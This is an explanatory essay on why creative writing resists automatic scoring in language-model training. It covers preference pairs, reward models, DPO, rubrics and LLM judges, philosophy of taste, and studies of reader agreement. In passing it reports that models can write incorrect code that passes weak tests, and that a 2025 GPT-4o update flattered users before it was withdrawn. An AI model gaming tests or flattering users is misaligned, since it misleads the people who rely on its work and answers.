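# Why creative writing and other unverifiable tasks still depend on human preference judgments

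## What an unverifiable task is and where human judgment enters training

A task is unverifiable if no automatic check can determine whether an output is good. Adding 348 and 275 is verifiable because a program can check whether a language model's answer is 623. Writing a short story about a funeral is unverifiable. A program can count the story's words and confirm that it mentions a coffin, but nobody has written a program that can determine whether the story is good. The same is true of poems, jokes and the tone of a conversation.

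The distinction matters because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by scoring their outputs. Developers first train a model to predict the text in a very large collection, which produces a base model. Post-training, meaning all the training that follows, turns the base model into one that answers requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Arithmetic is enough to score the sum, but the scores for the funeral story have to come from a person's judgment or from a machine that stands in for it.

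### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is a training score computed by an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how one team post-trained a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The team's checking function returned 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For math problems, it extracted the final answer from the model's text and compared it with the known solution. The training set held about 15,000 math problems and about 15,000 instructions with a constraint that a short program can test, such as a length limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds other domains that can be checked automatically: software, by running tests; formal proofs; factual questions, by looking up the answer in a database; and games, by the result.

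Developers like these rewards because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also says, in a guide to post-training, that the score is hard to game as long as it measures what developers want. That condition can fail even in software, where a model may produce incorrect code that passes weak tests.

Verifiable and unverifiable tasks lie on a spectrum. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places mathematics and code at one end, questions with loosely structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and extended dialogue at the other end. A single request can also mix the two. If the request is for "a funeral story of under 500 words", a program can check the word count, but a bad story can also meet the limit. Verifiable tasks can involve judgment too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a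 correctness check for mathematics or code doesn't settle whether to reward style, consistency or length as well, or by how much.

*What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever possible, and it includes many of its example tasks partly because they could be made verifiable. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help with the remaining tasks. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that many realistic language tasks are hard to check reliably, and that this drives a growing reliance on human feedback. When a task has no reliable check, developers use preference pairs, written rubrics or language models as judges, often in combination.

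### Preference tuning, step by step

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a judge chose. Comparing outputs is easier than writing them, so someone who could not write a good funeral story can still say which of two she prefers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives as one reason for the turn to comparisons that they are often easier to collect than expert examples. Teaching style was an early use of comparisons in training language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports experiments that used people's choices to train a model to continue a passage with more positive sentiment or more physical description.

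The procedure that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for a GPT-3 model to imitate. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts in the comparison data, far more than any other use.

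The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs.

They then fitted a reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to give a score to new outputs. It reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. To connect such numbers with people's choices, the researchers used a relation that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a reader chooses A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

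P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer funeral story A to funeral story B. The formula returns 0.6 when the gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The fitting procedure adds a loss of −ln P for every recorded choice, where P is the probability the formula gave to that choice. For these 100 readers, the total loss is smallest at exactly that gap. A 90/10 split corresponds to a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, and an even split to a gap of zero.

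Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding five points to every story about funerals changes no prediction about which of them a reader would prefer, so a score shows only how a story compares with others, not whether it is good in itself. (The InstructGPT researchers chose a zero point by setting the average score of their contractors' own examples to 0.) The formula also doesn't capture why readers split. A gap of 0.41 could mean that 100 readers all waver and lean slightly towards A, or that 60 love A and 40 cannot stand it.

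Finally, the formula ranks all outputs for a prompt on a single scale. If A beats B by 60 to 40, and B beats C by the same margin, the score gaps add up to 0.81, so A must beat C by about 69 to 31. Real readers' choices may not fit this pattern. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that the usual fitting procedure matches the data only if preferences follow the formula. The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons across all their tasks, not just stories.

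With a reward model in hand, the researchers could optimize the language model against it. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these new answers, which is the great economy of the method and also its weak point, since the reward model learned from a limited set of texts and its scores become unreliable far away from them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

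reward for output y = r(y) − β × ln(probability of y now / probability of y at the start)

If the tuned model is ten times as likely as the starting model to produce an answer, the penalty for that answer is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to raise its score. The 2019 experiments tested this on a small model with 124 million parameters, using an automatic sentiment score in place of human labels. As the model moved further from its starting point, the reward rose and the text became less natural. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty helps to preserve variety in the model's answers.

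Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They showed that at the optimum of the penalized objective, an output's score equals β times the logarithm of that same probability ratio, plus a term that cancels when comparing two outputs for the same prompt. DPO can therefore train directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one.

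### Rubrics and LLM judges

Both routes consume preference pairs in large numbers. Rubrics and LLM judges reduce the need to ask people for them.

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to education in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, their survey of rubrics for language models. They ask that the criteria be explicit, organized, separable from one another and independently checkable. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale, as a teacher might grade structure and argument. Others, which they call atomic, divide quality into yes-or-no questions.

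An atomic rubric for the funeral story might have three criteria: the reader learns something particular about the dead person, the point of view stays consistent, and the ending avoids a moral. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores an output by the weighted share of criteria it meets. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a story that meets only the first two scores 5/6, or 0.83.

The result depends on judgment, though it looks as exact as the check on a sum. Someone chose the three questions and their weights, and a person or a model still has to decide whether the ending avoids a moral. A language model usually makes that decision, which is why *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes rubric rewards as strongly dependent on the quality of the judge.

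An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs, usually without special training for the task. The Tulu 3 team used one to make preference pairs. Several models answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team averaged the four grades, took the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. A preference pair therefore need not record any person's preference. None of the four grades measures how well the prose is written, so a moving story and a flat one could easily get the same grades.

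A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba built one for creative writing. Given two texts, it writes principles suited to that pair, then a critique, and then a score between 0 and 10 for each text.

To prepare the model for training, the team collected sample critiques from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showing Claude each pair of texts in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time, although the order should have made no difference. The team kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs on which Claude matched the recorded preference in both orders. In the main training stage, the model being trained earned a point for scoring the recorded favorite higher and lost a point for scoring it lower.

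Jia and colleagues present this as a bridge between unverifiable tasks and verifiable rewards. It is one in the sense that a program can compare two scores with a label as mechanically as it compares an answer with 623. But the program verifies only agreement with a recorded preference. If the people or models that produced the label had poor taste, the check would reward poor taste just as reliably.

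### Four senses of dependence

Because developers can combine all these methods, the claim that creative writing depends on human preference can mean four things. People may supply the labels used in training, the data a judge learned from, or the standard for checking the judge's accuracy, or they may decide whether to release the model. Whether the dependence persists must be answered separately for each, since a system can depend on people in some of these ways and not others.

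Human judgment enters training most visibly through labels. InstructGPT depended on labels from its contractors, whereas the GPT-4o step in the Tulu 3 pipeline required no new human judgments. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used during reinforcement learning, a phrase that would cover choices by either people or models. Users can also supply labels without thinking of themselves as raters. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

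A developer who replaces human labels with a judge may still depend on them, because the judge's training data may include them. Jia and colleagues drew on a company collection of about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them on writing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge instead learns from the median score that several leading models give on each criterion, with no human label at that stage. But human preferences may have shaped those models too. OpenAI, for example, considers, among other things, whether users like the answers when it chooses reward signals for ChatGPT. Human preference can therefore reach a new judge indirectly, though nobody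 has measured how much.

Developers need to check a judge as well as train it. Anyone can redo the arithmetic if a judge marks a correct sum as wrong, but if it ranks the worse of two funeral stories first, a developer has little except readers' judgments to check it against. Jia and colleagues tested their generative reward model on 1,000 further writing preferences from the company's own data. A team that trained entirely on machine-made labels would still need a test like this before claiming that its judge evaluates writing well, and a test labeled by another model would raise the same question about that model.

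The last step is the decision to release the model. OpenAI's account describes two checks before launch: internal specialists spend time with each new model, which the company calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users try the new version while the company tracks their ratings and usage. In April 2025, some of the specialists felt that the updated GPT-4o was slightly off, but the users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, found within days that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and withdrew it. The company has since committed to blocking a launch on qualitative grounds even when the user trials look good.

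## The argument that no set of rules settles whether writing is good

At the start of the eighteenth century, a group of literary theorists known as *les géomètres* tried to bring mathematical rigor to criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* describes them as extreme proponents of a wider view that people judge something to be beautiful by reasoning from principles. If they had succeeded, a developer today could write their principles into a program that scores a funeral story automatically. Most philosophers who have written on taste since then think the project was hopeless. Their reasons are also relevant to rubrics, whose criteria are principles of the same kind.

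### Critics, votes and proofs

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume raises the difficulty that a reader's pleasure in a poem represents nothing outside the reader, so a thousand readers could have a thousand different feelings about it and none would be mistaken. Yet he says nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal. Hume compares such a reader to someone who thinks a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He observes that the idea that all tastes are equal seems reasonable only when the works are close in quality.

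Hume believed that composition has rules, but he denied that anyone could discover them by reasoning alone. He took them to be general observations about what has pleased people across countries and ages, so a rule has to be justified by what pleases readers. The Italian poet Ariosto wrote incoherent stories full of interruptions, and readers loved him. Hume thought Ariosto's clarity and invention outweighed his faults. But he added that if the supposed faults were the source of the pleasure, critics would have to stop calling them faults.

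Hume still finds a use for rules, which he explains with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. The key proves that the two men have fine palates, but they would have them even if nobody had found it. In the same way, an accepted principle can silence a bad critic who cannot see a fault, although better critics could see it before anyone had stated the principle.

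Hume's standard is the joint verdict of qualified critics, and he lists five qualifications: good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture), practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Practice includes reading the same work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and florid writing can please at first and then lose its appeal. He says that whether a particular person has these qualities is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. Scholars still dispute what he meant. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of at least four standards in the essay, among them a set of rules, an ideal spectator and the test of time. The essay supports relying on human judgment, but not just anyone's. On any of these interpretations, a contractor who reads two stories once and clicks on one falls far short of the standard.

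Immanuel Kant went further in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), arguing that nothing can compel people to agree about beauty. Someone who calls a flower beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree, while someone who enjoys its smell accepts that others may not. If a hundred people praise a poem, a reader may doubt her own taste, but she still cannot find the poem beautiful on their word alone. If someone cited the rules of famous critics to him, Kant would sooner conclude that the rules were wrong or did not apply than let them decide for him. He compared this to a guest who is told that a dish contains only ingredients he likes and still wants to taste it before judging it.

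Kant's argument counts against preference data as much as against rubrics. Developers who fit a reward model to recorded choices are relying on a collection of votes, and Kant says explicitly that votes cannot make a judgment of taste valid. A developer can reply that she only wants to predict what readers will like. That is a reasonable aim, but it is different from judging whether a story is good.

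### Why a full description is not enough

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley moved the argument from beauty in general to the words critics use every day, such as "graceful", "delicate", "moving", "trite" and "tightly knit". He called a term aesthetic if applying it takes taste. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can report that a novel has many characters or that a play's action takes a single day, but not everyone can tell that an episode strikes a false note. Sibley accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A poem is moving because of its words and their arrangement, for example. But he denied that any list of ordinary features could ever guarantee that an aesthetic term applies.

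He explained this by contrast with "intelligent", which also has no strict definition. Being good at chess always counts towards intelligence and never against it, and nobody can sensibly deny that someone with enough abilities of this kind is intelligent. "Delicate" doesn't work this way. A vase with pale colors and gentle curves may be delicate, but it may also be insipid, since virtually the same features go with both words. The same feature can even have opposite effects in different poems, as when regular meter and rhyme give one its strength and make another monotonous.

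Sibley also argued that two ways of repairing the list fail. The first is to add exceptions, as lawyers do when they say that an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud or duress. This fails because a person who knows that an object has all the features typical of grace, and none that usually spoil it, still cannot be sure that it is graceful. Describing the features more precisely would not help either, because the exact shade of color that makes one painting delicate can ruin the delicacy of another.

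Sibley accepted that rules can exclude an aesthetic description. A painting made up only of pale blue and pale gray bars on a fawn ground cannot be garish, and someone who thought it could would not understand the word. He also limited his thesis to descriptions such as "delicate" and set aside verdicts that a work is good, which his *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic*, in a collection of his papers published in 2001, names as a distinct class of judgment. A rubric for stories needs rules for two steps, from the words on the page to qualities such as tension or warmth, and from those qualities to a score.

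Sibley described how critics persuade one another. They point to details, offer metaphors, compare the work with others, repeat themselves and gesture. These methods work only if the listener can look at the painting or read the poem. Richard Wollheim turned that requirement into what he called the acquaintance principle in *Art and Its Objects* (1980). In a passage that the philosopher Robert Hopkins quotes, Wollheim says that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and that one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits. The principle implies that someone who knows only that a story met every criterion in a rubric is not yet entitled to an opinion of it.

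The acquaintance principle is more open to dispute than Sibley's claim. *On an apparent truism in aesthetics* (2003) points out that the principle is misleading if people can judge a work adequately from a description or from acquaintance with a substitute, such as a copy. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, defends it against alleged counterexamples, including works of conceptual art, while Tooming (2026) calls even its interpretation highly contentious. The case against rules does not depend on the principle, because even if a good description could sometimes justify a judgment of a story, it would not follow that a fixed list of features could justify judgments of stories in general.

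### The case for general criteria

Critics give reasons for their verdicts, and it is hard to see how something could be a reason in only one case. The philosopher Julia Peters describes the usual argument as having two premises, that the work has a certain quality and that works with that quality are better for it. If the second premise is false, the critic has described the work but hasn't supported the verdict.

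Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher, tried to supply premises of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*, he wanted criticism to have objective methods and standards that anyone could consult. *On the generality of critical reasons* (1962) proposes three basic criteria: unity, complexity and the intensity of a work's qualities, such as how menacing or how sad it is. Jovanović (2015) explains in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons* that, on Beardsley's view, these always count in a work's favor, and a work gets better if one of them increases and neither of the others decreases.

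This principle cannot rank every pair of stories. Suppose that a critic grades stories from 1 to 5 on unity, complexity and intensity, in that order. A story graded 4, 3 and 4 is better than one graded 3, 3 and 4, because it is ahead on unity and behind on nothing. To rank it against a story graded 3, 5 and 4, which is less unified but more complex, the critic needs weights for the criteria, and the principle does not supply any. Assigning the grades also takes taste, since "unified" is the first word on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms. Beardsley's criteria could therefore be entirely correct without making a story's quality automatically checkable.

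Sibley's more basic objection, which Jovanović also reports, is that the merits of a work interact, so their effect on the whole is not a sum. A novel can be psychologically convincing, epic in scope and politically acute without being good. Beardsley's choice of three criteria is also disputed. *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* keeps his idea that a work's value lies in its capacity to produce aesthetic experience, but argues that features beyond those three produce it too.

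In later work, though, Sibley still allowed for general reasons, holding that some properties count for or against a work by default. Being true to life counts in favor of a novel and stereotyped characters count against it, and a critic who claims the opposite about a particular book must explain why. Commentators disagree about how much generality this leaves. Anna Bergqvist reads Sibley as rejecting general reasons altogether, and *Why Sibley Is (Probably) Not a Particularist After All* (2011) disputes her reading. James Shelley's *Critical Compatibilism* (2004) argues that critics appeal to general reasons but not to general principles. If that is right, each line of a rubric may be a sensible question to ask about a story, but adding up the answers still does not settle whether the story is good.

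### A rubric and two funerals

A small rubric for the opening of a funeral story makes the problem concrete. It has three criteria, and a passage earns a point for each one that it meets:

1. The passage has at least three details that a reader could see, hear, smell, taste or touch.
2. Its longest sentence has at least four times as many words as its shortest.
3. It contains no stock phrase about death, such as "a better place" or "at peace now".

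Here are two invented openings:

> The undertaker had done up my father's top button. My father never wore it done up, and all through the second hymn I stood close enough to smell the starch, working out whether I could reach in and undo it before my aunt turned round. I couldn't. At the house somebody had left his slippers by the radiator, and they were warm.

> The church smelled of lemon polish and damp wool. A bell rang. My father's coffin was brown and smooth with six brass handles, the carpet was green, the organ was loud, and the bench felt hard under me while I sat there feeling sad that he was dead. Then we ate egg sandwiches, which were cold.

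Both get three points out of three. Each has four sentences, the longest of which has 36 words. But the first is much better written. Its details belong to one man, and the button gives the narrator a plan that fails. The second has more details, but they would suit almost any funeral, and it announces the narrator's sadness, which the reader had already assumed. In the first, the short sentence "I couldn't" ends the plan that the long sentence before it has built up, while "A bell rang" in the second is short for no reason. This verdict is a judgment of taste, and the only way to defend it is Sibley's way, by pointing at the words.

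A fourth criterion could require that the reader learn something particular about the dead man, but the second passage can meet it by making the coffin brown, "his favorite color", without getting any better. A stricter criterion might require the details to matter to the story. That would separate the two passages, but only because the grader now needs taste to apply it. In general, if a person without taste can check a criterion, a bad passage can probably meet it, and if checking it takes taste, the rubric still depends on the judgment it was supposed to replace. Such a rubric may still be useful because it helps the grader consider one thing at a time, but whether it improves training needs to be tested.

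Good writing can also break a rule. Suppose the first passage continued, "'He's in a better place,' said my aunt, looking round his kitchen." The stock phrase is now an unkind joke about the dead man, and it reveals something about the aunt. The passage would still lose a point for using it and rank below the one about the egg sandwiches.

### Excluding faults and ranking competent work

Rules work best when the request itself sets the requirement. A program can enforce a word limit, reject a sonnet with thirteen lines, and check much of the meter with a pronouncing dictionary. A rule against stock phrases is less reliable, as the aunt's remark shows, but a developer might still use it to discard many weak drafts, even though it would also discard a few good ones.

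Once the faulty drafts are gone, she has to choose between competent ones, and the rules don't settle that choice. Suppose one story scores 5 for detail and 3 for construction, and another scores 3 and 5. If detail has twice the weight of construction, the first story wins by 4.3 to 3.7, and if the weights are reversed, the second wins by the same margin. Nothing in either story determines which weights are right. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* goes further and argues that the qualities of even very similar works are incommensurable, so there is no rational basis for comparing them. That seems too strong, given how easily readers judge Milton better than Ogilby. It is more plausible for works of nearly equal merit, where Hume himself expected some differences that no standard could settle. He wrote that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus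 at fifty, and be at fault at none of these ages.

### Why a learned judge may succeed where rules fail

None of these arguments shows that a machine cannot judge writing, because they concern rules that a person could state and apply, and a reward model need not contain such rules. It learns from examples, and several of the same philosophers say that people acquire taste that way too. Sibley says that people learn aesthetic words from samples, and Kant thought that taste is the faculty that most needs examples.

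One could object that a trained model is itself a very long rule, since it computes a score from the words of a text by fixed arithmetic. Sibley did say that the trouble with rules was not simply their complexity. He claimed that no description of a thing's ordinary features can establish beyond question that the thing is graceful. But a reward model only has to match good readers' choices often enough to be useful, and Sibley allowed for that. He imagined a man with no taste who hides the fact by generalizing from what other people admire, and he granted that such a man "might frequently say the right things".

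He also expected the man to be unreliable, because a slight change in an object could upset the man's calculations without warning. This weakness would matter more in training than in a one-off test, because a model trained against a judge that overrates some kind of bad writing is likely to produce more of it. Whether current judges have this weakness and how often they choose as readers do are empirical questions, and the answers may depend on which readers a developer asks.

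## How far human readers agree, and how the answer depends on who reads

In 1982, the American psychologist Teresa Amabile published the consensual assessment technique, which measures creativity without defining it. Several people who know a field independently rate a set of works, such as poems or collages, using their own sense of what is creative. If their ratings agree closely enough, each work's average rating becomes its creativity score. Amabile's judges resemble the qualified critics in Hume's essay, except that she checked whether they agreed.

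A reliability coefficient estimates how closely a panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same kind, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) applies this measure to ratings of 431 stories of about five sentences, some by people recruited online and the rest by language models. Two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience served as experts, and their reliabilities ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, depending on the question. General readers, five to a story, reached only 0.43 to 0.71 on a subset of the stories.

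Even a high coefficient leaves room for a lot of disagreement between individuals, because averaging cancels out much of it. If r is the typical correlation between two raters and k is the number of raters, the reliability of their average is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the correlation between two raters is 0.3, they often disagree, but the average of ten such raters has a reliability of 0.81. If the coefficients for the five-sentence stories describe panel averages, the formula implies a correlation of 0.45 to 0.82 between the two experts and only 0.13 to 0.33 between two general readers. A developer who collects only one person's choice for each pair of stories does not benefit from averaging.

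### The ceiling on a judge's score

Disagreement among readers also limits how well any judge, human or machine, can score when a developer tests it against their choices. Suppose that 75% of readers prefer one story in every pair and 25% prefer the other. Two readers picked at random agree if both side with the majority or both side with the minority:

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625

If 75% of readers prefer the same text in each pair, two readers chosen at random will agree 62.5% of the time. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice will match a single reader 75% of the time, and no judge that gives everyone the same answer can do better. A score of 70% is therefore close to the best possible on this kind of test, though it would be poor on an arithmetic test.

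The highest accuracy a judge can reach rises if several readers label each pair. With three readers, the panel's majority matches the majority of all readers about 84% of the time, so a judge that always picked what most readers prefer would score about 84%. Anyone comparing the accuracy of LLM judges needs to know how many readers labeled each pair.

Some pairs divide readers more than others, so the rate at which two readers agree gives only a range for the best score a judge could get against single readers. If every pair splits readers 75 to 25, the best possible judge scores 75% and two readers agree on 62.5% of pairs. If readers are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible judge also scores 75%, but two readers agree on 75% of pairs. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so the best possible score for a judge predicting their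 choices is between 72.6% and about 84%. Narrowing the range requires many readers per item, which is one reason large archives of votes on jokes are useful.

Disagreement among readers limits how accurately a judge can predict one reader's choice, unless the judge has information about that reader. For example, a judge told that a reader dislikes sentimental endings can predict her choice even when most people would choose differently.

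### Disagreement among professionals

Professionals would rarely disagree if disagreement came mainly from carelessness or inexperience. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,000 judgments by 28 professional designers, video editors and other creative workers in 13 countries. They judged advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages (the web pages visitors see first) and desktop apps made by models such as GPT Image 1.5, Veo 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the work was prose, so the results apply to fiction only by analogy.

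For each prompt, the professionals compared four outputs in pairs and rated each one from 1 to 5 on adherence to the prompt, usability and visual appeal. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all judges rank the outputs in the same order and would average 0.2 for five judges with unrelated rankings. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 when the professionals wanted early ideas to 0.549 when they judged nearly finished work. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333, with a low of 0.293 in between. With five judges, a W of 0.549 means an average correlation of 0.44 between two judges' rankings, and a W of 0.293 means an average of 0.12.

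The professionals' comments help explain why the two kinds of work went in opposite directions. They agreed about faults such as illegible text and broken layouts, which still distinguished better advertising images from worse ones at the end. By then all the landing pages worked, and the judges said they chose by personal taste. They also agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. One reviewer found an advertising image stylish, like fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap. Hopkins and Nulty's team concluded that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they don't. With about five judges for each kind of work, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern matches the earlier argument that rules can exclude faults without ranking competent work.

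A developer might respond by modeling each expert separately. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, using nine experts who had scored business proposals, again not creative writing, on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, predict the exact score an expert gave. Without examples, it was right 34% of the time for one expert and 2% for another. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a few of each expert's scores, its accuracy ranged from 22% to 46%.

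Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Using a method that makes targeted changes to a model's internal values, they gave the model a description of each expert's background, first alone and then with the criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one. Sibley's view that no stated rule fully captures taste would predict this, but there are more ordinary explanations. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalizing, and a larger model might have made better use of the criteria.

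### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on literary prose, which compared how two groups of readers judged the same texts. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing, including the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They paid the writers $75 an excerpt for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers worked from 20 sample excerpts by each author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same material.

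The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. The training data excluded the original passages that the writers had to imitate.

Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. Three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. The trained writers were the 28 people who had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own work. The 516 general readers were college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through the website Prolific.

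| Readers | Question | AI chosen, prompted models | AI chosen, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers | Style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | Quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers | Style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios are easy to misread because they are the square of the ordinary odds. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one, and these are reciprocals because readers had to choose one or the other. The paper gives percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the same arithmetic gives them for the prompted models. Trained readers' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means they preferred the human excerpts by nearly three to one. That is a clear margin, but much smaller than the eight to one the ratio seems to imply.

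Trained and general readers would have given a developer opposite answers about the quality of the prompted models' writing. The trained readers also agreed with each other more about quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For quality, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI excerpt, two trained readers would agree on about 77% of pairs and two general readers on about 55%.

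Given those rates, the highest agreement a judge of quality could reach is between 77% and 87% with a single trained reader, and between 55% and 66% with a single general reader. A judge that only identified the human excerpt and chose it would match the trained readers 73% of the time. The general readers' preference for AI writing was small on any one pair but consistent over thousands of choices, so they were not choosing at random, and training on their choices would push a model towards that preference.

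After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. The comparison is not exact, because it covers fewer authors and only one of the three models. On quality, the trained readers' kappa rose to 0.67, but they preferred the AI excerpts only 58% of the time overall. They must therefore have favored AI in some pairs and people in others, and largely agreed on which. This is good evidence that trained readers can share a standard that does not depend on whether a person wrote the text. The general readers' kappa on quality barely changed, at 0.12.

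The result also weakens the claim that better writing has to come from better preference data. Chakrabarty and colleagues improved the author-specific models by training them to imitate published books, without using anyone's choices between excerpts. Readers' judgments were needed only to find out that this had worked. The models still depended on the taste of the books' authors and editors.

### Stories and poems in other blind tests

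Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a larger test with general readers, *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). In the main experiment, 1,682 people each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers labeled each story as written by a person or by an AI, sometimes falsely. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed were human.

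In two further experiments, people read one story of each kind and guessed which was which. They did no better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who claimed expertise in fiction did not.

With 1,682 readers, the ratings of these six stories are precise, but they are much weaker evidence about AI stories in general, because three unusually good or bad choices on either side could change the result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used many more stories and fewer readers. They gave 100 prompts to 100 students and to ChatGPT, and each of 380 readers rated one of the 200 resulting stories. Readers found the AI stories as novel and entertaining as the students' stories, but less absorbing. The two experiments' results on absorption may differ because of the stories, the human writers or the version of ChatGPT, and neither experiment can show which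 is responsible.

Trained and general readers disagreed again about the five-sentence stories, this time over creativity. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that general readers rated the models' stories as more creative than the human ones, as did three LLM judges. The experts' ratings were more in line with automatic measures, which scored the human stories as more novel, surprising and varied. The experts were also much better at identifying the machine-written stories. But there were only two experts, both graduate students, so their ratings reflect only the taste those two shared.

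Poetry had produced a similar dispute earlier. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that non-expert readers generally preferred ChatGPT's imitations of well-known poets to poems by the poets themselves. Readers rated the poems on qualities such as creativity, atmosphere and emotion. In *Technologies of Literature*, Christian Gelder and other literary scholars object that the researchers chose these qualities in advance and asked people who seldom read poetry. They argue that the experiment showed only that such readers prefer formulaic, unintimidating poems to difficult ones. They also cite the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who read all fifty AI poems and found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in any of them.

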